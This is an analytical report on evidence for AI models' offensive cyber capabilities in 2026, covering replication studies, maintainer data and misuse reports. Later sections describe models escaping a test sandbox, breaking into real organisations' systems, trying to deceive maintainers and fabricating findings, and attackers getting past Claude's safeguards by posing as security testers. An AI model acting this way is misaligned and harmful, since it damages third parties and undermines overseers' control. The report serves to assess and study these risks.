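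Semgrep then repeated the test with only the relevant function. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.6 Plus recognised the FreeBSD flaw, at least in outline, in 31 of 32 runs, up from 2 of 32 with the whole file. Semgrep's text and tables give different success rates for the fifth model, DeepSeek R1. On the OpenBSD function, four of the five models found part of the flaw in every run, but complete answers remained rare, with one each from Opus 4.6 and Qwen. DeepSeek R1 listed all the components twice, but in at least one of those runs it concluded that the code was safe.

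### How much the help mattered

Semgrep and Vidoc both tested Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so their results show how the same model performs in different set-ups. The table counts runs in which the model's main finding was the right flaw. Semgrep's figures include partial descriptions, while Vidoc's include only exact matches.

| Set-up | Opus 4.6, FreeBSD | GPT-5.4, FreeBSD | Opus 4.6, OpenBSD | GPT-5.4, OpenBSD |
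|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep: whole file, one short request | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Semgrep: relevant function only | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 (1 complete) | 8 of 8 (0 complete) |
| Vidoc: agents search the file in pieces | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Opus 4.6 succeeded on the OpenBSD flaw in none of eight runs with one set-up and in all three runs with Vidoc's. If the set-up made no difference, the chance that all three successes would fall in Vidoc's runs is 1 in 165, or 0.6%. The difference between the two models in Vidoc's test is less certain, because with three runs each, a split of three successes against none would arise by chance 10% of the time between equally good models.

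Semgrep objects that AISLE's prompts described how the flaw worked, so the models only had to confirm an answer. Fort acknowledges that the prompts often contained hints, and calls the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in an unaided search. He argues that a good scaffold would pick out the suspicious functions anyway. Vidoc's test partly supports him, since the model's own plan isolated the FreeBSD function. But the plan also produced 41 other pieces, and Vidoc does not report how many false alarms they led to. Dividing one file into pieces is also much easier than finding that file in an entire operating system, a task Anthropic's scaffold left to Mythos Preview.

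Semgrep's whole-file test, by contrast, was unfair to the models it tested. Semgrep says it followed Anthropic's method, but Anthropic's scaffold also let the model run the program, test its guesses and try many times. None of the three companies ran its own test on Mythos Preview, so Semgrep's result can't show that Mythos Preview would have succeeded where the other models failed.

Previously unknown flaws are better evidence of what older models could find, because nobody could have put the answer in the prompt. AISLE says its system has found more than 180 externally confirmed vulnerabilities in over 30 projects since mid-2025, using models from several developers. Semgrep's *Mythos* (2026), an essay by the company's founder, cites two researchers who used existing models to find more than 100 flaws in operating-system kernels in 30 days, at about $4 per flaw. Expert teams could evidently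 find serious flaws with AI before Mythos Preview, but these records don't show how many more Mythos Preview would have found for the same money and expert time.

### The cost of false alarms

A model that called all code flawed would get a perfect score on a test that contained only flawed code. Soon after AISLE published its results, a reader, Chase Brower, gave one of the small models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. AISLE then ran six models three times on each version. They flagged the flawed code in all 18 runs and the repaired code in 12 of 18.

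The second figure is a false-positive rate, the share of sound cases that a test wrongly flags, and here it is 67%. Suppose that a program has 1,000 functions, one of them flawed, and that these rates hold throughout:

- real finds: 1 × 18/18 = 1
- false alarms: 999 × 12/18 = 666

Only one report in 667 (0.15%) would be correct. A reviewer who spent half an hour on each could need more than 330 hours, or about eight working weeks, to find the real flaw. Sound functions so outnumber flawed ones that even a 1% false-positive rate would produce ten false alarms for each real find. The rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for real finds to match false alarms.

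The false-alarm rate in a real program would probably be lower than 67%, though AISLE didn't measure it. The 67% comes from a single function that closely resembled a flawed one, and Fort suspects that the prompt encouraged the models to look for flaws. AISLE also ran too few trials to show that any model was reliable. GPT-OSS-120b correctly called the repaired code safe three times out of three, but a model guessing at random would do that one time in eight.

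Three of the six models wrongly flagged the repaired function every time, so running a model again and taking a vote wouldn't necessarily help. The most common argument was that a certain length could be negative, which the program's number format rules out. Fort accepts that such errors would overwhelm maintainers and says the system around the model has to catch them. But the errors also weaken his case for having many cheap models search everywhere, because a wider search produces more false alarms as well as more finds.

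Building a working exploit is one of the best ways to rule out false alarms, because a successful attack proves that the flaw exists. Semgrep's founder makes this point in arguing that Mythos Preview's biggest advance was in exploitation. A model that can build attacks is therefore more useful for finding flaws, even if it is no better at spotting suspicious code. Epoch AI likewise thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws probably lies mostly in fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws are serious. However, filtering this way also discards real flaws that the model can't exploit.

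### From describing an attack to building one

AISLE also tested whether models could reason about exploiting the FreeBSD flaw. It told them which of the system's defences were missing and asked how an attacker might proceed. All seven models in its results table chose a suitable general approach. AISLE graded their answers from B to A, although one answer referred to system functions that don't exist.

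AISLE then told the models that the attack code was too large for the space the flaw made available. Mythos Preview had solved this problem by delivering the code in parts, but none of the other models proposed that. Several suggested alternatives that Fort considered plausible, though he acknowledged that the one he liked best might fail in practice. AISLE gave the models no tools, so none of them built or ran an exploit. Vidoc did not attempt the full attack either, and Semgrep tested only whether models could find the flaws.

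A good description of an attack is weak evidence that a model can carry it out. The description can skip details that would make the real attack fail, and here AISLE had told the models about the flaw, the missing defences and the obstacle. ExploitBench, which required working exploits, showed a much larger gap between Mythos Preview and other models. Fort himself suspects that Mythos Preview's real lead is in inventing such attacks, though he expects that giving other models tools would narrow it.

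### What the studies refuted, and what the headlines added

The other models' successes count against the idea that only Mythos Preview could find these flaws, but not against Anthropic's account of what that model did. Fort says AISLE is "not claiming Mythos is not capable", only that Anthropic exaggerated how exclusive the model's abilities were. The April studies support his claim about finding flaws, although the other models had help. The studies did not test whether other models could match Mythos Preview's exploits.

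The studies also cover only a few flaws, which Anthropic had chosen to publish. Vidoc acknowledges that it could check only published flaws. Even so, it claims in its title to have reproduced Anthropic's findings, and it writes that public models can "already achieve much the same results". Its table lists exact matches for five of ten combinations of model and flaw, and no exploits.

Press coverage made stronger claims than the studies did. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* opens by saying that two studies suggest small, openly available models can reproduce most of the analyses Anthropic had displayed, but only AISLE tested such models. Vidoc used two of the strongest closed models then on sale. The article also says that AISLE's models found other "workable" ways round the obstacle in the FreeBSD attack, although AISLE never tried any of them. It reports the false alarms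 on repaired code, and the possibility that Mythos Preview was still ahead at building exploits, only further down, so someone who read just the headline and opening would come away with a much stronger conclusion than someone who finished the article.

### How long a lead lasts

A company's claim that only one model can do something may stop being true within a few months. AISI estimates how quickly this happens by finding the closed model that performs about as well as a new open-weight one, then counting the months between their releases. In July 2026 it applied this method to GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, released four months before it, on narrow cyber tasks, and Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it, on cyber ranges. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6.

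AISI gives the range result less weight because it has few ranges. It also can't tell whether a stalled model lacks the hacking skill for the next step or can't sustain a long plan. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* points to long plans as the main weakness. At the end of 2025, every model with published results scored zero on Irregular's multi-stage attacks. Closed models began to complete some in early 2026, and Kimi K3, the Chinese model that AISI and CAISI tested in July, has since done so too. Irregular thinks the closed models' remaining advantage is more in reliability over a long operation than in security knowledge.

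Uren (2026) prematurely declared the argument over in the June headline *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. The best open-weight model that month matched closed models older than Mythos Preview, and the stronger Kimi K3 still achieved no full exploits on ExploitBench in July.

The situation changed with Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. Z.ai's own figures, reported in August in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), put GLM-5.3 ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, which uses known flaws, with a score of 84.5%, but behind both at building exploits. In late September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". In its simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's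 safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anyone could now download a model that was strong at building exploits, less than six months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview.

Outsiders soon provided evidence of those skills. In an Epoch AI report, *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Because a published fix shows where the flaw is, this is evidence about building attacks rather than finding flaws. It is still much stronger than the evidence AISLE had in April, because these exploits worked.

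*Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, October 2026) placed GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's combined scale of cyber benchmarks, where it scored about as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The lag seems longer in cyber skill than in general ability, for which Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag at four months in May. Lee and Barry's figure is at the upper end of AISI's range from July, but the two groups used different tests and models, so the comparison doesn't show that the gap had widened.

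AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reports that the gap has "broadly held". Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose parameters Moonshot AI released in November, performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, from June, on three new ranges with stronger defences than the old ones. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. The five-month lag falls within AISI's earlier estimate of four to seven months. That estimate would also have predicted an open-weight match for Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, and GLM-5.3 appeared in August. AISI had warned in July that its estimate could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat that spring's unusually large jump.

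## What software maintainers recorded

Tests on known flaws can't settle Anthropic's most repeated claim, that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious zero-days. Maintainers are best placed to judge it, since they look after a program's code and decide whether a reported flaw is real, how serious it is and whether to fix it. In April 2026 they had hardly begun assessing Mythos Preview's findings.

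### Why confirmation took months

Carlini and colleagues extrapolated the total from the 198 reports that hired experts had reviewed. The model's severity rating was within one level of the experts' in 98% of them. If the other findings were similar, Anthropic would have found more than a thousand critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones. But the sample wasn't random, and the ratings came from paid reviewers, not from maintainers deciding whether to change the code.

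Outsiders couldn't check the rest because Anthropic followed coordinated disclosure, the usual practice in the security industry. Whoever finds a flaw tells the maintainer privately and delays publishing the details, so that attackers don't learn of it before users have a fix. Anthropic describes the convention as 90 days from discovery, or about 45 days from the release of a patch if that comes sooner. Carlini and colleagues promised to reveal their hashed flaws no later than 135 days after reporting them, which meant 20 August for a flaw reported on 7 April.

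The 90-day disclosure period starts only when Anthropic sends a report, and most reports were waiting for human review. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 of 23,019 candidate flaws to maintainers. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity, who works for the security-data company VulnCheck, calculated in June that reporting the full list would take about 2.4 years at this pace. Garrity also found ten flaws that had passed the 90-day mark without publication. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) that Anthropic plans to introduce a 30-day disclosure period for high- and critical-severity flaws in January 2027.

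### Thousands of findings, hundreds of fixes

Anthropic (2026) keeps running totals on a public dashboard, last updated on 2 November. The May figures below come from its earlier update and from a post on the mailing list of the security project Openwall (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
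| Flaws that maintainers have patched | 97 | 629 |

The 629 patches are the best available count of flaws that maintainers thought worth fixing. They are 12% of the flaws reported, up from 6% in May. The November total covers all severity levels and all Claude models, so it doesn't confirm that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws. Maintainers had "acknowledged" 3,635 reports, but Anthropic uses that word for any reply.

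The outside security firms that Anthropic pays to review findings have confirmed many more. By November they had examined 6,376 candidates and judged 6,009 of them (94.2%) valid, so it is fairly safe to say that Claude models have found thousands of real flaws. The number of serious flaws is less certain. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 candidates that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% deserved one of those two ratings. Applying the second figure to all 6,202 candidates that the model had rated that way gives about 3,870 serious flaws. The claim of "thousands" of serious flaws was therefore probably right, though it still rests on extrapolation.

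Maintainers seem stricter than the hired reviewers. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. The close agreement on severity in April did not hold in larger samples.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower number of fixes, 217, though both numbers come from Anthropic. Cornelißen explains that 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, its public list of hashes, while 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied. The larger number is the better measure of how many flaws maintainers have repaired.

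VulnCheck also searched public records for CVEs (entries in the standard catalogue of known vulnerabilities) that credit Anthropic. It found 442, up from 40 in its first count in April, and knew of attackers exploiting only two of them. The 442 make up about 0.5% of the year's CVEs. That share is less damning than VulnCheck suggests, because maintainers fix some flaws without requesting a CVE, and Anthropic's partners can fix their own products without crediting anyone. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Cornelißen runs a rival AI search for flaws, so neither critic is disinterested.

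VulnCheck has a stronger case about the burden on maintainers. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without outside review, so the 94.2% figure does not measure their quality. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a service called OSS Scanner, which now sends unreviewed reports to open-source projects that sign up for it. In May, Anthropic said that some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

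### Firefox

The best support for Anthropic's claim comes from Firefox's maker, Mozilla. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its April releases, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mozilla credits Mythos Preview with 271 of them, all fixed in Firefox 150, and rates 180 of those high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Outsiders reported 41. Mozilla found the remaining 111 itself, about a third of them also using Mythos Preview, which would bring the model's total to roughly 300.

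Mozilla worked with Anthropic on the search, but it had little to gain from inventing flaws in its own product, and more than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Mozilla also published twelve bug reports that it would normally have kept private for several months, including one on a 20-year-old flaw, so outsiders can judge a sample. There are not 271 separate CVEs because Mozilla groups the bugs it finds internally, and three CVEs for Firefox 150 cover 316 bugs.

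Mozilla gives a "high" rating to bugs that ordinary browsing could trigger. It usually judges them by how the program crashes, without building an exploit, so the rating doesn't mean that Mozilla had a working attack. In most cases an attacker would need to combine several such bugs to take over a user's computer.

According to Anthropic's update, Mozilla had found less than a tenth as many flaws in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Schneier's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* quotes a Mozilla statement that puts the number at 22. But Mozilla had also changed its methods. After fixing the first bugs that Anthropic sent it in February, it built its own search system, which writes and runs test cases to prove that a suspected bug is real, and spread the work over many machines. Even with Opus 4.6, this system found what Mozilla calls "an impressive amount" of unknown vulnerabilities.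 Mozilla credits both the better models and its own better techniques for the April result, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

### curl

The best-known sceptic is Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) calls the launch of Mythos Preview "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". He had accepted an offer of access but never received it, so someone else used the model to scan curl for him. He writes that the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team checked them for several hours and accepted one, of low severity. Of the others, three were false alarms about documented behaviour and one was an ordinary bug.

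Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier AI tools, which had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. He acknowledged that those tools had easier bugs to find, and that the model might do better on other software. He also praised the report's descriptions of about twenty other bugs, hardly any of which were false alarms.

Epoch AI inferred that earlier tools had already found everything in curl that Mythos Preview could have found. But curl's June release fixed a record 18 vulnerabilities, and Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* credits AISLE with six of them and Mythos Preview with one. AISLE says Stenberg's post prompted a wave of research. By November 2026, the maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year.

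The May scan therefore probably missed a good deal, and its method may be part of the reason. Copies of the model read the files in parallel, and the main session then checked each suspected flaw against the source code. Anthropic's scaffold and Mozilla's system also ran the program to test suspected flaws. The scan shows that access to Mythos Preview doesn't guarantee a long list of serious flaws, but one scan with a weaker method doesn't show what the model could have found in curl.

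Curl later signed up for OSS Scanner, and in November Anthropic sent it 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email, rating 44 low and one medium. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the maintainers confirmed five, all low. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs at all, and one was so wrong that following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about. (Stenberg doesn't know which Claude model produced them.)

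Of those 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified real problems, but only 11% identified vulnerabilities. Curl had recently tightened its definition of a vulnerability, which lowered the second figure. The difference matters for Anthropic's 94.2% figure because its *About this dashboard* (2026) counts a finding as valid even if the maintainer won't fix it or someone has already reported it.

In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) writes that the general rise in AI-assisted searching had brought his team more than one security report a day, twice the 2025 rate, and that the reports were better than ever. He was spending almost all his working time on them. But curl's last high-severity vulnerability dated from October 2023, and researchers had found only low- and medium-severity ones since.

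### AISLE's reply

After its April tests on Anthropic's published flaws, AISLE made a second argument, based on new flaws it had found itself. Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* compares the two companies by the credits maintainers gave them in public advisories. On FreeBSD, each had three CVEs. In the April release of OpenSSL, software that encrypts much of the web's traffic, AISLE had five and Anthropic had one, for a flaw AISLE had reported 63 days earlier. Over three releases, AISLE had found 20 of the 23 vulnerabilities disclosed in OpenSSL. Fort claims only that AISLE matches Mythos at finding flaws, not at exploiting them.

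Like AISLE's earlier record, these credits are a poor measure of which system is better, because they don't show how long each company searched or how much it spent. They also leave out flaws still awaiting disclosure, of which Anthropic had thousands. On curl, AISLE had been searching for months, while the Mythos result came from one scan. Fort also chose which projects to compare. Anthropic's dashboard lists a dozen published flaws in wolfSSL alone, so a tally for that project might look quite different.

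### The model or the money

According to Anthropic's May update, its partners had collectively found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month. Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and judged the false-positive rate better than that of human testers. The security company Palo Alto Networks released more than five times its usual number of patches. According to Epoch AI, the company also said it had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, but with several leading models, including OpenAI's. Outsiders can't verify these totals without seeing the flaws behind them.

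Public records also show a rise. Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity CVEs of 21 notable organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. These counts probably understate the increase, since a CVE can appear long after the bug is discovered and, as with Firefox, one CVE may cover many bugs.

The increase coincided with the release of Mythos Preview, but also with a surge in spending. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and OpenAI had started a similar programme, Daybreak. Companies also put more staff on the problem. Epoch AI concluded that older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as thorough a search.

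A tester could separate the effect of the model from that of the budget by running an older model and Mythos Preview on the same version of the same program, with the same scaffold, and giving each model both a small and a large budget. In an invented example, Opus 4.6 finds 20 real flaws for $10,000 and 120 for $100,000, while Mythos Preview finds 45 and 270. The better model multiplies the number of flaws found by 2.25, and the bigger budget multiplies it by six. Someone who compared only the old model on the small budget with the new model on the large one would see a 13.5-fold increase and might credit all of it to the model.

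Both models should search the same code before any flaws are fixed, because otherwise the first model would find the easy flaws and leave only harder ones for the second. Maintainers should judge the reports without knowing which model wrote them, and record how long each report takes to review. If Epoch AI is right that Mythos Preview's main advantage is fewer false alarms, the benefit would show up as much in the hours maintainers save as in the number of flaws found.

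In April, Anthropic published a similar test by Carlini and colleagues, who gave each model one run at each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels of severity, and Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview also took complete control of ten programs, which Opus 4.6 never did. The test held the number of runs constant but not necessarily their cost, and a crash isn't always a vulnerability. Still, basic crashes only slightly more than doubled, while Firefox fixes rose twelvefold, which suggests that much of the rise in fixes came from Mozilla's new system and the extra effort. Mozilla could test this directly, since it says changing the model in its system is "trivial".

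## Reports of real attacks and of break-ins during tests

Maintainers' records show that models find real flaws, but contain little evidence about who uses models to carry out attacks. AI companies hold much of that evidence because they can see what customers ask their models to do. Outsiders often have only the company's own account of an attack.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

The best-known report is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. In the ten days after detecting the operation, it banned the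 accounts involved, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

The attackers had built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that divided each attack into small tasks and gave them to copies of Claude. They told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. A person chose each target. Claude then surveyed the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, broke in and sorted the stolen data. People approved the move from surveying to attacking, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of what to take. Anthropic believed this was the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale".

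Anthropic disclosed some details that make the campaign less impressive. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as by claiming to have passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. The attackers also used mostly ordinary open-source tools. Disclosing these details makes the account somewhat more credible, since a company that only wanted to impress people could have left them out.

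### What the 80–90% measures

The report's most quoted claim is that Claude carried out 80–90% of the campaign, but Anthropic has described what this figure measures in several ways. The report says that Claude performed 80–90% of "tactical operations" and that humans contributed 10–20% of "total effort". Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, testified to Congress that December. He first applied the figure to work that previously required people and then, in his written statement, to the campaign's tasks (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

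An AI's share of an attack can refer to different quantities. Its share of the tasks depends on how finely someone divides up the work. Its share of the effort depends on how many minutes of a person's attention count as equal to an hour of computing. Its share of the work that people used to do depends on a guess about how the attack would have gone without AI.

If the figure were a share of time, it would probably be higher. In one of the report's two examples, Claude works for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude works for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. In both, Claude's share of the time would range from 86%, if Claude took the shortest time and the person the longest, to about 99% in the opposite case.

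Graham also gave a preliminary estimate that Claude did the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator. That would make Claude's share ten out of eleven, or 91%, so the percentage may be a rough estimate of labour saved.

None of these versions seems to include the work of building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told the reporter of CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that this was the hardest part and that people did it. Suppose that during the attacks Claude did 90 hours of work and people did 10, so that Claude's share was 90%. If people had already spent 200 hours on the framework, Claude's share of the whole project would be 90 hours out of 300, or 30%. (These hours are invented, because Anthropic published no such totals.)

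Anthropic based its estimate on the pace and pattern of activity, which peaked at several operations per second. No person types that fast, so software must have been sending the requests. But a simple script can send them just as fast, so the pace doesn't show how many of the decisions Claude made.

### Critics, supporters and the search for corroboration

Reports on intrusions usually include indicators of compromise, which are traces such as the addresses of the attackers' computers. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, explains that other organisations use these to check whether the same attackers have targeted them. Anthropic published no indicators, named no victims and didn't explain in its report why it blamed China.

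Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained nothing defenders could act on and described only off-the-shelf techniques. The technology news site The Stack contrasted it with a report the security firm Volexity had published a month earlier about another group it believed was linked to China. Volexity did publish indicators. It also thought the group was using a language model, citing the group's nonsensical decisions and the pace and variety of its campaigns, but conceded that no single piece of evidence could prove this.

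Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies and research labs. Some of these recipients could have checked parts of the account, but the public doesn't know whether they did. Klein also gave some grounds for blaming China. The attackers' infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and the targets matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The attackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. He said there was more evidence that he couldn't disclose.

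Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta had released such models, so he also had an interest in the matter. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but noted that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had accelerated. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, wondered why Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose owner was likely to catch them, and suggested that they might have wanted publicity.

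Other experts found the account believable and disagreed mainly about how much Claude did alone. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Mike Wilkes of Columbia University called the attacks trivial and said the largely autonomous coordination was the new and frightening part. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thought the autonomy was probably overstated, but said the invented findings and low success rate were plausible. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen doubted the 90% figure because linking the stages of an attack without human checks remained difficult.

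More than a year later, no victim, government or security firm appears to have published independent evidence of the campaign. Many have repeated the story, which can make it look well supported even though all the evidence comes from Anthropic. MITRE's entry on the campaign in its standard catalogue of attack techniques seems to take every technique from Anthropic's report. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) relied on the same report, though it called the operation only "partially autonomous". Lee's *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* presents the campaign as established fact and describes the targets as American, whereas Graham's written statement refers to foreign governments and global companies.

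Someone probably misused Claude in roughly the way Anthropic described. The account is detailed, partly unflattering and consistent with what the model could do. But outsiders can't check the 80–90% figure without the logs and a clear statement of what Anthropic measured.

### Two claims that outsiders corrected

Outsiders were better able to check a claim about ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper released in April by the MIT Sloan School of Management, claimed that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks. Two of its four authors worked for Safe Security, which sells cybersecurity products. In September, *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) repeated the exact figure, 80.83% of 2,800 incidents, and said it came from "comprehensive, real-world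 data".

Security researchers began to criticize the paper in late October. It cited CISA advisories as evidence, but Gooding (2025) reports that none of them mentioned AI. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes Beaumont's argument that firms which investigate break-ins keep finding the same causes, mainly stolen passwords and unpatched devices. That doesn't rule out AI, since a criminal might have used a model to write the message that tricked someone into giving up a password, but the burden of proof was on the paper. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that MIT Sloan withdrew the paper, and Techzine reports that the school promised a revised version. The claim had circulated for more than six months, although anyone could have found its main weakness by reading the advisories the paper cited.

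The other case, also from 2025, involved a real program. The security company ESET discovered PromptLock and announced it as the first ransomware powered by AI. It turned out to be an experiment by researchers at New York University, whose framework, according to CyberScoop, used a publicly available version of ChatGPT to automate much of a ransomware attack. ESET was right that the program used a language model, but no criminal group was behind it, and it was not evidence that criminals had started to use such tools. To show that someone has used malicious code, investigators need a victim or an attacker as well as a sample of the code.

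### Break-ins during tests

Better evidence came from accidents in the summer of 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment by exploiting a zero-day vulnerability. They then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, an OpenAI agent entered one outside system because that system held information about the benchmark the agent was trying to solve.

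The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models were attempting capture-the-flag tasks and had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that had built the tests, had left the internet connection open. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, which the first search had missed, and reported that a wider search of about 481 million transcripts had found no others as serious.

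Other developers and testers soon reported similar events. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* reports that OpenAI's models broke into a real website during another of Irregular's tests because the site had the same name as the fictional target. AISI recorded 19 actions against real people and organisations in its own tests, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Some were attempts to deceive people who maintained software. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) report break-ins by Meta's and Google's models.

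Unlike cyber ranges, these real systems had no deliberately planted attack path. In each run in Anthropic's four incidents, a single copy of Claude actively worked for between about 10 and 34 hours. No person approved its steps, whereas people had done so in the GTG-1002 campaign. Anthropic could reach only two of the first three organisations at the time, and neither had noticed the intrusion. However, the earliest incident dates from January 2026, so none of them shows what the older models available to GTG-1002 could do.

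The targets in Anthropic's first three incidents were also easy. Claude got in through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords, and found no complex flaws. One model scanned about 9,000 targets before it compromised one company. That is enough for a criminal who will accept any victim, but a spy usually needs to get into a particular organisation, and this incident doesn't show that the model could do that. The results fit AISI's earlier conclusion that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks. OpenAI's first incident is stronger evidence of skill, because its models had to find and use an unknown flaw to get out.

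There is less independent evidence than the number of disclosures suggests. Irregular built the tests in all four of Anthropic's incidents and in OpenAI's second one, and two of the break-ins happened because a fictional company shared its name with a real one. AISI's 19 actions came from what it called "a few connected behaviors", so the split of 17 to two is a poor measure of the difference between the models. Six runs in 141,006, about one in 23,500, is not a success rate, because the total includes runs in which the model never tried to attack an outside system.

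Companies have less reason to invent accidents like these than to exaggerate a test score. The accidents embarrassed them and exposed them to complaints from the victims, who could dispute a false account. Anthropic also published a lightly redacted transcript of the most worrying run. Its explanation of the models' behavior has proved less reliable than its account of what happened. In July it said that the models had mostly believed they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that they had been too ready to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, and said that it shouldn't have relied so heavily on the models' own statements. METR, an independent evaluator, agreed to investigate. Anthropic's revision affects how to judge the models' conduct, but not whether the break-ins happened.

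Anthropic, AISI and OpenAI had all switched off or reduced the usual safeguards, so these events show what the models can do rather than what a customer could get them to do. Anthropic later found that the filters on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked the first three incidents. Axios had to correct its story about them because the connection was already open, so Claude had not "escaped" from anything.

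### Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report

GTG-1002 got past the safeguards on a public model, and others have done so since. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic met several of the objections to the GTG-1002 report by publishing indicators of compromise for several groups and explaining more of its reasoning about who they were. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, reports that security experts largely applauded the new report. In it, Anthropic called the 2025 campaign "suspected" state-sponsored, which was more cautious than its wording at the time, though it also used "suspected" for other state groups.

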